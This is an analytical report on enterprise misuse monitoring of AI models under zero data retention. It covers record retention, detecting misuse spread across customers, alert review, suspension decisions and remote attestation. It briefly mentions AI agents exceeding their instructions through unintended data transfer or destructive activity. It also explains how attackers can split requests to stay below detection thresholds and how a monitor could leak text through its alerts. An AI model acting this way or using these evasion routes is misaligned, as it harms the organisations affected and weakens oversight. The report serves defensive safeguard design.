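- An alert automatically extends the lock on the related records, and on earlier records from the same account, before the customer receives it. The extension ends when the case closes or after 180 days, unless the developer gives a written reason to renew it.
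- The customer may disable its key in an emergency but must tell the developer within an hour. It may not destroy the key while any record that depends on it is still within its retention period.
- The developer may compare the storage with its index every day and make test reads without notice. It shares the results with the customer.
- If storage fails, the developer queues new records for up to six hours and then suspends the covered models. A separate monthly limit applies to failures that prevent it from reading old records.
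- The customer explains any missing or altered records within two working days. Deliberate deletion is grounds for ending the contract.
- When the retention period and any extension are over, the customer deletes the records and the developer deletes the matching index entries.

These duties should continue after the contract ends. Otherwise, a company misusing the model could cancel its subscription, close its cloud account and destroy the evidence without breaking the terms. A customer that wants to close the account before the records expire should first have to move them to an independent company, which would keep them encrypted until then.

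## Finding misuse that is spread across several customers

Suppose a thief steals API keys from a bank, a hospital, a retailer and a law firm, and uses all four to prepare one attack. Each organisation may have only a quarter of the evidence, even if it keeps perfect records.

### Four customers and one thief

In the earlier worked example, a misuser sent two suspicious requests a day, and the probability of misuse passed one half on day 15. If the thief divides those requests evenly among four customers, each customer's store receives one every other day, or 15 in a 30-day window. The odds of misuse in each store then rise to only 1.5¹⁵ (about 438) to 99,999, a probability of about 0.4%.

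| Customers the thief uses | Suspicious requests in each store after 30 days | Probability of misuse, judged from one store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Over 99.99% |
| 2 | 30 | 66% |
| 3 | 20 | 3% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.4% |

With four customers, each store would need 58 days of records to reach one half. An even split suits the thief best, because if half the requests went through the bank, the bank's store alone would pass one half on day 29. Splitting also keeps the traffic on each key closer to its owner's normal volume and lets the thief continue after losing one key.

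However, a thief who uses more customers' keys has more chances of being caught. The 0.4% is based only on weak signals in the requests, and a customer might also notice somebody using its key from an unfamiliar place. If each of the four had a 30% chance of noticing, there would be a 76% chance that at least one did. That customer would cancel its key, but the other three wouldn't know their keys had been stolen too unless somebody told them. Warning them is much easier than combining evidence that no customer has noticed.

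The problem could be worst among large banks. Anthropic discussed the design of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. If most of them adopt it, a thief who targets these banks will leave evidence in a separate log store at nearly every bank attacked.

### What "across accounts" means

Anthropic says it needs to store data to correlate it "across time and accounts", and OpenAI lists bad actors who "coordinate across accounts" among the risks its system addresses. Neither announcement defines "account". A large company can have thousands of user accounts, so both phrases could refer to activity within one customer.

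EFS sends its alerts to the customer, which favours this narrower meaning. If an alert drew on conversations from the bank and the hospital, neither could read the other's conversations. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes restricting one user or a whole organisation, including organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), but no restriction that covers several organisations. That page is about enforcement, though, and OpenAI may look for patterns across organisations even if it restricts them one at a time.

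Neither announcement rules out comparing customers. When customers buy directly from the developer, every prompt passes through the developer's servers, so its software could score each prompt on arrival and compare scores across customers without opening anyone's storage. The main obstacle in that case is permission, because Anthropic describes itself as the data processor for direct customers, and under EU law a processor may use personal data only as the customer instructs. The contract should therefore state whether the developer may compare customers and what an alert could reveal about one customer to another. Otherwise, a customer should assume that monitoring covers only its own records.

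### When a cloud provider runs the detection

Buying through a cloud provider divides the evidence further, because AWS doesn't share the text it retains on Amazon Bedrock with a model's developer. Suppose the bank and the hospital buy Claude directly from Anthropic, the retailer uses Bedrock, and the law firm uses the version Google manages. Even if Anthropic compared requests across all its direct customers, it would have only 30 of the thief's 60 suspicious requests and would pass 50% on day 29. Amazon and Google would have 15 each and would stay at 0.4%.

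AWS's statement covers inputs and outputs but doesn't mention scores or alerts. AWS could therefore give Anthropic a risk score for each account without sharing any text, if its customers agreed.

A cloud provider can also see some things a developer can't. AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic to most OpenAI models on Bedrock, as well as Fable traffic from customers outside EFS. If a thief used Claude for one step of an attack and an OpenAI model for the next, AWS could have evidence of both. AWS doesn't document whether its software compares them.

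### Comparing customers without pooling their text

Gogia, the Greyhound Research analyst, told CBINEWS that security teams have used derived indicators for a generation, and that a system based on them is harder to verify than to build. A developer could compare several kinds of indicator without collecting the conversations.

**Account and payment data.** OpenAI classes account details, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from customer content. Comparing payment details could reveal that one criminal runs several front companies. It wouldn't expose the thief in this example, because each stolen key is linked to its victim's payment details. The developer would have to compare network addresses, client software and the timing of requests instead. A careful thief can use a different address for each key, and innocent companies sometimes share an address because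 they use the same security service.

Restricting where a key works may be easier than tracing a thief who uses it. OpenAI tells customers of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, to set up a list of permitted network addresses before sending requests. A key stolen from such a customer would not work on the thief's own computer, although an intruder inside the customer's network could still use it.

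**Per-user identifiers.** Each customer assigns its own safety identifiers to its users. If all customers derived them from email addresses in the same way, a developer could recognise a dishonest contractor who worked for several of them. But email addresses are easy to guess, so hashing them wouldn't hide people's identities from anyone with a list of likely addresses. Companies that resell access may also refuse to use shared identifiers. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, welcomed EFS in Anthropic's announcement because "customer data and identities never leave our side".

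**Threat indicators** are details, such as a domain name or the hash of a malicious file, that identify a known attack. Once the bank had found the thief, the developer's software could search the other three log stores for the same details. The search should happen quickly because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes. Anyone who obtained the list of indicators would learn what the defenders knew.

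Developers already exchange some information about threats. Anthropic cites its membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, as an example. Customers could also compare alerts with each other, since Anthropic's Safety Cases contain no prompts or responses. The obvious place for large US banks to do this is the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which helped design EFS and whose members include the banks' security chiefs. The hospital and the retailer would need a different arrangement.

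In the worked example, each store could send the developer one number, the sum of the logarithms of its likelihood ratios, which is 15 × ln 1.5, or about 6.1. The four numbers would be as informative as the combined record. They add up to 24.3, and a total of 11.5 is enough to raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to one half.

It is hard to know which four accounts to add together. Among 10,000 accounts there are over 400 trillion possible groups of four, and many innocent groups will have high totals by chance. The developer needs another connection between the accounts, such as a shared network address. Embeddings could provide one, as in the detector by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, which groups similar requests. But researchers have sometimes been able to reconstruct much of a text from its embedding, so a law firm would have to treat embeddings as confidential too.

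The alert categories and severities that OpenAI receives today wouldn't be enough, because in this example none of the four stores would reach the threshold for an alert. A useful summary has to include accounts that look only slightly suspicious.

### Matching lists with private set intersection

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method for finding the items that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Suppose the bank's software has extracted two domain names, P and Q, from suspicious conversations, and the hospital's has extracted Q and R. Both use the same public hash function to turn each name into a number. Each chooses a secret exponent, 3 for the bank and 7 for the hospital. After every calculation, they keep only the remainder from dividing the result by 101.

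1. The bank raises its numbers to the power 3 and sends them to the hospital.
2. The hospital raises what it receives to the power 7 and returns the results in the same order.
3. The hospital raises its own numbers to the power 7 and sends them to the bank.
4. The bank raises those to the power 3 and looks for a match with the results from step 2.

| Domain and owner | Starting number | After the owner's secret power | After both powers |
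|---|---|---|---|
| P, bank | 12 | 11 | 29 |
| Q, bank | 40 | 67 | 26 |
| Q, hospital | 40 | 83 | 26 |
| R, hospital | 70 | 9 | 22 |

The order of the powers doesn't affect the result, so Q becomes 26 either way, and the bank learns that the hospital also has Q. With numbers this small, the bank could work out R by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers so large that this is impractical.

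The method finds only exact matches, so it misses a domain name that differs by one letter. It also doesn't stop a participant from adding guesses to its own list to find out what is on the other's. Comparing 1,000 customers in pairs would take 499,500 comparisons, so a central service would have to organise them.

Even a correct match can reveal something sensitive, because the bank learns that the hospital may have an intruder. The developer's software could run the comparison and warn each victim without naming the other.

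Meta's *How Advanced Browsing Protection works in Messenger* (2026) describes a deployed system that warns people about malicious links in encrypted chats while protecting the privacy of the links they click. This shows that private checks can work in a large consumer product, although looking up one link is simpler than comparing records across companies.

### Joint analysis inside protected hardware

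Some processors can analyse data in a protected area that the computer's owner can't look into. After remote attestation confirmed which software was running there, the four customers could each release their decryption keys to it. The software could then read all four sets of conversations together and output only an alert. This would preserve more of the developer's ability to connect misuse across customers than any other method, because the detector could use the full text.

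Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes such an environment, in which AI can process a user's messages without Meta or WhatsApp having access to them. Outside researchers can check the system. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* gives summarising messages as an example use. Each request concerns one user's messages, whereas misuse detection would bring many companies' confidential text together, so a single flaw could expose all of it.

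Sending only suspicious requests would limit the damage, but at the same cost as OpenAI's selective recording.

| Method | What companies already do | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment data | Developers hold it for direct customers | A stated policy of comparing it between business customers |
| Per-user identifiers | OpenAI restricts single users within an organisation | One code for the same person at several customers |
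| Threat indicators | Developers exchange information about attackers | Searching every customer's store for a shared list |
| Numerical summaries | Anthropic keeps classifier results under ordinary ZDR, and OpenAI receives alert categories | Adding up scores for linked accounts below the alert threshold |
| Private set intersection | Meta checks links privately, which is a related task | Matching details between customers' stores |
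| Protected hardware | Meta built it for single users' WhatsApp requests | Analysing several customers' text together |

A developer could start with scores and connection data, which its servers can produce as they answer each request. Next, it should search every customer's log store for the indicators of a confirmed attack, because it could then warn the other victims without waiting for new cryptography.

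### Improving a classifier without the conversations

Anthropic can't train its classifiers on EFS conversations, but it can study misuse in records it holds, including those from its consumer plans. Consumer records contain few examples of a bank testing its own defences, so a classifier trained mainly on them may keep flagging such tests.

Synthetic cases can fill some of the gap. Staff or AI models write simulated attacks, along with harmless work that resembles them, and the developer trains the classifier on both. But the simulations include only attacks that somebody has imagined. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of simulated attacks and the same share of real attacks like them, but only 30% of other real attacks. If those other attacks make up 40% of the real total, the classifier catches 66% of real attacks overall.

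Customers can also volunteer real conversations, as OpenAI lets them do when they appeal. Innocent customers have the strongest reason to do this, so the examples would be skewed. If 20 of 100 alerts are real misuse, and customers share half of the false alarms but only a tenth of the real cases, the developer receives 40 harmless conversations and 2 that show misuse. Misuse would then make up about 5% of the examples, compared with 20% of the alerts, and a classifier trained on them without correction would miss too much misuse. The examples might also include no privileged legal work.

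According to Abdullahi, customers' security teams review the transcripts that EFS flags and report back to Anthropic. Even a one-word verdict on each alert would help Anthropic set a better threshold. But a verdict alone couldn't show what in the conversation caused a false alert, so reviewers should also choose a reason, such as "authorised security test", from a fixed list.

Customers' verdicts on alerts are biased toward dismissal. A busy reviewer may dismiss an alert to clear the queue, a company may prefer not to admit that its agent attacked somebody, and a criminal organisation will call every alert false. If 20 of 100 alerts were real and reviewers wrongly dismissed 5 of them, the alerts would appear to be 15% accurate instead of 20%. The developer might then raise the alert threshold and miss more misuse. Comparing similar customers would help the developer find wrong verdicts. If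 one bank dismisses 99% of its alerts and its peers dismiss 80%, the developer should ask that bank why.

Anthropic could also train the classifier inside each customer's account and collect only the changes to its weights, a technique called federated learning. Those changes can reveal something about the customer's text, so Anthropic would need customers to agree to an exception to the ban on training with EFS data.

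### Estimating what the software missed

Verdicts on alerts can't reveal misuse that never triggered an alert. The customer's reviewers could read a random sample of unflagged activity, but real cases are too rare to find reliably this way. If 1 account in 100,000 is misusing the model, checking 3,000 random accounts has a 97% chance of finding nothing. Checking accounts just below the alert threshold is more productive. If 1 in 200 of those were misusing the model, checking 3,000 would find about 15. This would still miss attackers whose requests all look ordinary to the classifier.

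Comparing the cases found by two independent sources gives a rough estimate of the total number of cases. Say the software finds 40 cases, the customers' other security tools find 20, and 10 cases appear in both. The software caught half of the other tools' cases, so it may have caught half of all cases, which would make the total 80. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The method needs only counts and a way to recognise duplicates, but it underestimates the total if both sources tend to catch the same careless attackers.

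Outsiders can also help find misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, includes bug bounties and outside threat intelligence among the ways to learn of failures. A bug bounty pays researchers who find a way past the safeguards. These researchers are likely to find a prompt that works on their own account, but much less likely to reproduce a month-long campaign that uses keys stolen from four companies. Threat intelligence covers real campaigns, but mostly those that a victim or investigator has already noticed.

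### Searching for a newly discovered threat

When a developer writes a detector for a new kind of attack, the developer's software can search the records each customer still has stored, without the developer's staff reading them. The developer should at least receive the number of customers with a match, because a match at one customer suggests a local problem, while matches at forty suggest a campaign.

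Someone still has to discover a new attack first, often by noticing something odd that no detector was built to find. An AI model inside the customer's account could do some of this work by reading the unusual conversations and writing a general description of the technique, without names, code or business details. The customer would check the description before releasing it to the developer.

A model's description of an attack could be enough for developers to write simulated attacks and train a better detector. But the model might leave out an important detail or include one that identifies the customer. Customers might also refuse to release descriptions of embarrassing attacks, so developers would learn least about those.

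## Reviewing alerts and acting when the customer holds the evidence

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the monitoring software detects signs that someone is using the bank's account to break into another company. Only the bank's staff are allowed to read the conversations, and under EFS only they are certain to receive the alert. The developer can suspend the bank's access at any time, but would have to do so without knowing what the conversations contain.

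### From alert to resolution

| Step | Who knows | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening each request | The developer's software | The software, which can block the request | Seconds |
| Finding a pattern | Software that the developer or cloud provider runs | The software, which creates an alert | Depends on how often the analysis runs |
| Delivering the alert | The customer, and in OpenAI's system also OpenAI, which learns the category and severity | Nobody yet | Depends on how often the customer's systems collect alerts |
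| Reading the conversations | The customer's reviewer | The reviewer, who judges whether it is misuse | Minutes if someone is on duty, days if not |
| Stopping the misuse | Whoever has received the alert | The customer can cancel a key or stop an agent, and the developer can suspend access | Minutes after the decision |
| Closing the case | The customer, plus the developer if the customer reports back | The customer closes the alert, and the developer decides whether to restore access | Hours to weeks |

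If nobody at the bank reads alerts at weekends, this one will go unread for 55 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. The classifiers that screen each request will still be running, but they may not help much because the attack has already got past them.

One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement said EFS gives it "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected". The customer controls its own response, but Anthropic didn't promise to leave enforcement to customers. The two organisations need to agree beforehand who does what. Otherwise, Anthropic might wait for the customer to investigate while the customer assumes Anthropic has already stopped the attacker.

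### How many alerts are false

Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions in a month and 10 of them are misuse. The detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 99,890 | 99,990 |
| Total | 109 | 99,891 | 100,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or about 8%, flag actual misuse. Harmless sessions outnumber misuse sessions by almost 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produces more false alerts than true ones.

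An error rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. The detector that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations, which would mean about 1,470 false alerts here. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing 109 alerts would take 27 hours a month, but reviewing 1,479 would take about 370 hours, more than two full-time jobs.

A reviewer who closed all 109 alerts without reading them would be right 92% of the time but would miss all nine cases of misuse. A high rate of correct decisions therefore doesn't show that a customer's review works. The useful measure is how many of the nine cases the reviewer recognises.

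### Do the customer's staff review better?

When Anthropic describes customers' teams as trained and cleared, it means trained and cleared to handle restricted information. Someone with permission to read a drug-safety report may not know what the early stages of a cyberattack look like.

The customer's staff are better placed to clear false alarms. They can check whether the bank had scheduled a security test that night, or phone the engineer and ask. A reviewer at the developer has little beyond the conversation, and an attacker can easily write "this is an authorised test" in a prompt. But the developer's reviewers see attacks on many companies and may recognise a technique that a bank's analyst sees once a year.

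These invented figures show how the two strengths might affect the 109 alerts.

| Reviewer | False alerts cleared, of 100 | Real cases recognised, of 9 | Cases escalated | Share of those that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's analyst, trained and with enough time | 95 | 8 | 13 | 62% |
| Developer's reviewer | 80 | 8 | 28 | 29% |
| Customer's analyst, rushed or untrained | 98 | 3 | 5 | 60% |

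A customer's analyst with time and training finds as many real cases as the developer's reviewer and accuses fewer innocent people. A rushed analyst misses six of the nine real cases. But about 60% of the cases each of the customer's analysts escalates are real, so a developer that hears only about escalated cases could easily mistake the rushed analyst for a careful one.

Many customers will struggle to provide the time. Gogia pointed out that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to them rather than removing it. Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner told CBINEWS that such designs may make it easier for banks and hospitals to adopt AI. If both are right, some of the burden will fall on hospitals with small security teams.

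Most of the cost is paying staff to wait for alerts. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 35. A regional hospital could hire a monitoring company instead, but that would add another outside vendor. Anthropic's alerts contain no conversation text, so the monitoring company could receive them and wake the hospital's own reviewer without seeing anything confidential.

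Gogia's description fits the work of reading and investigating. The developer still has to decide whether to suspend a customer, which is harder when the developer's staff can't read the evidence.

### Running the four cases

Review by the customer works well when a thief has stolen the bank's key. The bank knows that its payment software sends requests from its own servers, so traffic from elsewhere stands out. The bank also wants to stop the thief and can cancel the key without asking anyone.

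The bank should also keep the thief from seeing the alerts. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, which documents how customers' software collects alerts about AI agents, includes an example that uses an API key for the project concerned. If the bank uses the same key for model requests and alerts, a thief who steals it may also be able to read the alerts. A separate key held only by the security team would prevent this.

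If the thief attacked other companies, someone has to warn them. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic identified the targets and notified them. Under EFS with fully automated review, only the bank can find the victims' names in the text, and its lawyers may advise against contacting them. The contract should require the bank to warn the victims or give their names to someone who will.

When an employee misuses the AI, the outcome depends on who reads the alert. The bank can compare the alert with door records, work assignments and other logs that no developer has. But if the employee works in the security team, they may receive the alert themselves. Sending each alert to two departments that report to different managers, such as security and compliance, reduces that risk and adds little work. A company of ten people may have to use someone outside the company as the second recipient.

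An AI agent that exceeds its instructions can do damage before anyone reads an alert. OpenAI sorts its agent alerts into possible unintended data transfer, data access and destructive activity, plus a category for everything else. Each alert includes the time, the model and the request's ID number. The reason field, which otherwise holds only a short description of the category, is blank for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The bank needs its own record of request IDs to find out what the agent was doing.

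The alert also includes a field called "request_paused". If it is "true", OpenAI has registered a block, but OpenAI warns that this does not confirm that the response stopped, so the bank has to check whether the agent is still running. OpenAI advises customers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and to stop the agent if no reviewer is available. These checks protect against a fast agent better than any review of stored records.

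Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, described EFS as helping customers spot misuse of Claude. When the organisation itself is the misuser, it already knows about the misuse. The alert then goes to the suspect, who can dismiss it, invent an explanation or change tactics.

Suppose instead that a front company runs 1,000 sessions and half of them are misuse. The same detector would flag 450 misuse sessions and, on average, 0.5 legitimate ones. The company would dismiss every alert, even though almost all of them would be correct. False alarms are a good reason to let honest customers review their own alerts, but not to rely on a front company's review.

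A developer could notice the difference from the alert rates alone. The honest company in the earlier example produces about one alert per 1,000 sessions, and the front company produces 450. A high rate is a good reason to ask what a company does, but it doesn't prove misuse, because a firm that tests its clients' defences for a living would have one too.

### What a developer can do without the text

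| Action | What the developer needs | What happens if the customer is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a response for more checks | A suspicious request | A short wait |
| Block a request | A score above the threshold | A task fails, perhaps halfway through |
| Withdraw one model or capability | Repeated alerts of one type | Some work stops, and other services continue |
| Block one user | A stable code for that user, supplied by the customer | One person loses access |
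| Suspend the organisation | Severe or repeated alerts | Every service that depends on the developer's models stops |
| Ask for evidence | Any alert | Staff spend time on it and may have to disclose something |

Anthropic and OpenAI both document steps short of suspension. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes steering or stopping a response, as well as acting against the account. OpenAI may hold back a response to a suspected user until extra checks finish, so the user sees nothing if the response fails them.

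For its specialised security models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access if an organisation's suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. Further requests then return the error code "cyber_policy". Where safety identifiers allow OpenAI to suspend one user instead of the whole organisation, it does so only after human review and warnings. Under ZDR, it also blocks individual requests that look suspicious. OpenAI doesn't publish the numerical thresholds, which makes it harder for attackers to stay below them and for customers to plan around them.

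OpenAI describes the process for zero data retention (ZDR) customers as largely similar to the one for other customers, but its staff can't read ZDR customers' conversations. Any human review before a suspension would presumably have to rely on alert categories, severity and the account's history.

Two OpenAI procedures involve a seven-day period, but it starts at different points. In the GPT-5 procedure described earlier, an organisation usually has seven days after a warning before it loses access. For the security models, OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back "before the 7-day period ends", which implies that the suspension comes first and lasts a week. A bank that confused the two could plan on a week to investigate when its service had already stopped.

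A "cyber_policy" error can arrive in the middle of a response, so an agent might receive half of a configuration file. The customer's software should discard the partial response, stop the task and notify a person. If it retries, the developer may count each attempt as another suspicious request. If it automatically switches to another company's model, an attacker's task may continue there.

In the GPT-5 procedure, OpenAI completely blocks a user's identifier after a high-confidence violation and says it can't currently unblock one. An employee blocked by mistake would need a new identifier, but a dishonest company could also issue new identifiers to get round the block. OpenAI could ask for an explanation whenever a customer replaces a blocked identifier.

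### Repeated alerts and the security team

Waiting for several alerts about the same person removes many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 employees share the 100,000 sessions equally and the 100 false alerts fall on them at random. A particular employee has about a 0.015% chance of getting three or more in a month, so a three-alert rule would wrongly flag somebody roughly once every six or seven months. If one employee were responsible for all ten cases of misuse, the rule would almost certainly flag them.

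But false alerts cluster among certain users. If 20 security engineers triggered 80 of the 100, they would average four each, and the rule would suspend access for about 15 of them every month for doing their jobs.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme reviews applicants and approves a particular person or service for a particular project and model. OpenAI could therefore set a higher alert threshold for approved engineers, or withdraw a specialised model from one project without affecting the bank's payment service. Approval doesn't include ZDR, so the bank would have to arrange that separately.

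### When to suspend a service

The developer should compare the harm of suspending an innocent customer with the harm of letting misuse continue. If continued misuse would be ten times as harmful, suspension is worthwhile once the probability of misuse exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. A single alert in the earlier example implies a probability of 8%, which is just below that threshold. If the customer is a hospital that uses the model to prioritise emergency patients, wrongly stopping the service might be five times as harmful as letting misuse continue, and the developer would need to be 83% sure of misuse before suspending it.

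The developer can become more certain about an alert without reading the text by asking the customer to explain it by a deadline. Suppose customers explain 95% of false alerts within an hour, because the explanation is simple, but only half of the real ones. A missed deadline is then ten times as likely when the alert is real, and it raises the probability of misuse from 8% to 47%. That would justify suspending most customers but not the hospital. If a customer has nobody on duty at night and misses half its deadlines whether or not the alert is real, the developer learns nothing from a missed deadline.

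A criminal organisation can answer quickly too, so the developer should ask for evidence it can check. A company that says it was testing a client's defences can send the client's signed permission, and the developer can phone the client to confirm it. Neither step requires the customer to share the conversation. If the customer does share conversations, the developer can compare them with the hashes in its index to confirm that nobody has edited them, although the customer could still leave out the worst ones.

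The developer has a conflict of interest as well. A large bank may pay it millions of dollars a year, and being unable to read the evidence is a convenient reason not to act. The people who decide on suspensions should therefore not report to the sales department.

The developer and the customer can both make a mistaken suspension less harmful. If a hospital uses separate projects and identifiers for its emergency service, its billing software and its programmers, the developer can suspend the programmers' access without affecting patient care. The hospital should also be able to run the emergency service without the model, which it needs to do during ordinary outages anyway.

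### Terms for access and escalation

These terms would give the developer back some of its ability to confirm misuse and act on it.

| Term | What it costs in confidentiality | Is it already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| A named person acknowledges a severe alert within one hour and gives a verdict within 24 | The developer learns the verdict and a short reason | Customers report back to Anthropic, but neither company has announced a deadline |
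| The developer receives a copy of each severe alert, without text | The developer learns that the customer had an incident | Yes at OpenAI, which receives the category and severity. Unclear at Anthropic |
| The storage system preserves the related records before the alert goes out | The text exists for longer | Anthropic preserved such records on its own servers under the June rule |
| An independent, cleared reviewer reads disputed cases | One more outsider sees the relevant conversations | Neither company has announced one. US broker-dealers can appoint an outside party with access to their records |
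| In an emergency, a reviewer reads the records without waiting for the customer | Outsiders see flagged conversations against the customer's wishes | Partly. OpenAI can start reviewing a customer's later flagged content after written notice |
| The customer can appeal | The developer sees whatever the customer chooses to share | Yes at both companies |

The first two terms reveal little and would help in all four cases, so a developer should insist on them. The acknowledgement has to come from a person, because software could acknowledge every alert within a second. The developer also has to define "severe" narrowly enough for its staff to keep up with the alerts. If 1,000 customers each produced 109 alerts a month and 1 in 20 were severe, the staff would receive about 180 severe alerts a day.

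News of an incident can be sensitive. If a listed company's alerts suggest that someone has broken into its network, a person at the developer could trade on that knowledge, so only the enforcement team should see the copies.

An independent reviewer would be most useful when the customer can't share its evidence with the developer. A law firm, for example, could choose a lawyer bound by similar duties of confidentiality. The reviewer would read the conversations in the firm's own account and send the developer only a conclusion, such as "authorised test" or "misuse by an employee". Whether this would preserve legal privilege depends on the country, so the firm should check before an alert arrives. If the customer alone chose and paid the reviewer, it could pick a lenient one. It would be better for the developer and customer to agree on a short list of reviewers in advance and share the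 cost.

Emergency access is the most intrusive term. Some customers have already discussed something like it. According to a statement from the banks' group in Anthropic's announcement, eight of its members worked with Anthropic to define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". The announcement doesn't give those conditions, but a workable version could be:

- The alert is severe and of a type that the contract lists, such as work on a biological weapon or an intrusion in progress.
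- People outside the customer's organisation could come to serious harm within days.
- The customer has missed its deadline, or the customer itself is the suspect.
- One senior person at the developer and one at the reviewer's organisation both approve the access.
- The reviewer reads only the flagged conversations and those directly linked to them, and can't copy or export them.
- Access ends after 24 hours unless both people approve it again, and the customer receives a log of every conversation the reviewer opened.

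The customer has to give the reviewer working permissions and a way to decrypt the records when it signs the contract, because it will be too late to arrange them during an emergency.

Emergency access would work best with an honest customer whose security team isn't answering. A malicious organisation would probably notice the reviewer in its audit log and could withdraw the encryption key. The developer should then suspend the organisation immediately. The developer might never learn what the conversations contained, but it would have stopped the misuse of its own models.

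Appeals matter more when the developer acts on less evidence. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says the company may explain its decision to the affected user, may reassess it in light of new information, and will reverse it if an appeal succeeds. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that from July to December 2024 the company banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals (about 3% of bans) and overturned 1,500 bans (about 4% of appeals). These figures don't measure how many bans were mistaken, because a person banned by mistake may open another account or stop using the service instead of appealing.

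A hospital can't do that so easily. Its contract should promise an answer from a person within a few hours. For a critical service, the developer should also consider restoring a restricted version during the appeal, one that can't run code or reach outside networks. The hospital could then keep summarising patients' notes while its security team worked out who had been using its key.

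## Verifying the arrangement with attestation, audits and planted tests

Even if the bank and the developer agree to every contract term suggested so far, the bank must still trust the developer's claim that the monitoring software sends out only alerts, and the developer must trust the bank's claim that somebody reads them. Anyone checking the arrangement has to examine privacy, coverage and detection separately.

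| Question | Who most needs the answer | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy: does the software read and release only what the developer promised? | The customer, which answers to its own clients for the text | Remote attestation |
| Coverage: does the software run on all the traffic it should? | The developer, which doesn't control the storage, and any customer that relies on the monitoring | Comparing the records with the developer's index, plus a controls audit |
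| Detection: does the arrangement catch misuse in time for someone to stop it? | The developer and public authorities, because many victims are outside both companies | Planted test cases |

Evidence that a monitoring program protects privacy may not show that it detects attacks. A program that read no records would pass any privacy check, and even reading every record doesn't guarantee that a program will catch any attacks. The bank and the developer may also accept too low a detection rate, because the bank wants few interruptions and the developer wants to keep the bank's business. A regulator therefore needs some evidence from other sources.

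### How remote attestation works

Confidential computing means processing data in a protected area of a computer's hardware, as suggested earlier for comparing several customers' records. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running in that area. Cryptographic methods could in principle protect the data instead, by letting software analyse text that stays encrypted throughout, but *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for running AI models on widely available protected hardware, notes that they are still too slow for large models.

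If the bank's monitoring worked this way, the steps would be:

1. The developer publishes the monitoring software and its hash, the kind of fingerprint described earlier. Say the hash is 7c41, although real ones are much longer.
2. When a server loads the software into the protected area, the processor hashes what it has loaded. Engineers call the result the measurement.
3. The bank's key service sends the server a random number. The processor puts this number in a report, along with the measurement, the version of the processor's own internal software, and a public key that the monitoring program has just created. It signs the report with a secret key unique to that chip.
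4. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the measurement against the published hash. It also checks the random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the key for the bank's records so that only the program that created the public key can unlock it.
6. The program decrypts the records, analyses them and sends out an alert if it finds something.

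Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* compares the protected area to a vault that receives private data only after attestation shows it is genuine and untampered. If an engineer at the developer added a line of code that copied prompts to a file, the measurement would no longer be 7c41, and the key service would not release the key. Without attestation, the bank's audit log would show only a normal decryption.

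The bank, or someone it trusts, has to control the key service and the list of acceptable measurements, because if the developer controlled both, it would be checking itself.

Publishing the software would let attackers study the classifier to learn how to avoid it. The developer could instead publish only the outer program, which controls what the classifier may read and what may leave the protected area. The classifier's weights would stay secret, though the processor would still measure them. The bank couldn't tell what the classifier was looking for, but it could confirm that only an alert could leave the protected area.

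How much a secret classifier could leak then depends on the size of the alert. OpenAI receives only a category and a severity from Private Safety Processing. Eight categories and four severity levels, for example, would allow 32 different alerts, so each would carry five bits. A classifier that sent 100 false alerts a day could leak about 62 characters of text daily, plus whatever it could encode in their timing. An alert with a free-text description could leak far more.

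### What attestation can't prove

Attestation depends on the hardware. Someone with physical access to a server may be able to tamper with the connection between its processor and its memory. If they extracted the chip's signing key, they could use an ordinary computer to produce attestation reports that looked genuine. Strict physical security at the data centre helps, as does refusing reports from processors with known flaws. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users must still trust the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself.

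Software updates are a more routine problem. Each new version of the classifier has a new measurement, which the key service won't recognise until somebody approves it. If the developer updated the classifier three times a week and the bank took a day to approve each version, the bank would be using an outdated classifier for 72 of the week's 168 hours. The bank could accept anything the developer had signed, but attestation would then prove only that the developer had approved the software.

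I think the outer program should change rarely, and the bank or its auditor should review each change before it takes effect. The classifier's weights could change at any time, as long as the developer first added the new hash to a public log. The developer could then respond quickly to a new attack, but couldn't secretly give one bank a special version.

Attestation also can't show that a program has received every record, so it wouldn't reveal that an administrator had deleted some. If attestation extends to the program that answers requests, an outsider could inspect that program and confirm that it never returns a response without writing a record. Somebody would still have to compare the stored records with the index.

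A correct measurement also doesn't show how well the classifier detects attacks, because a classifier that caught 10% of them would produce as valid a report as one that caught 95%.

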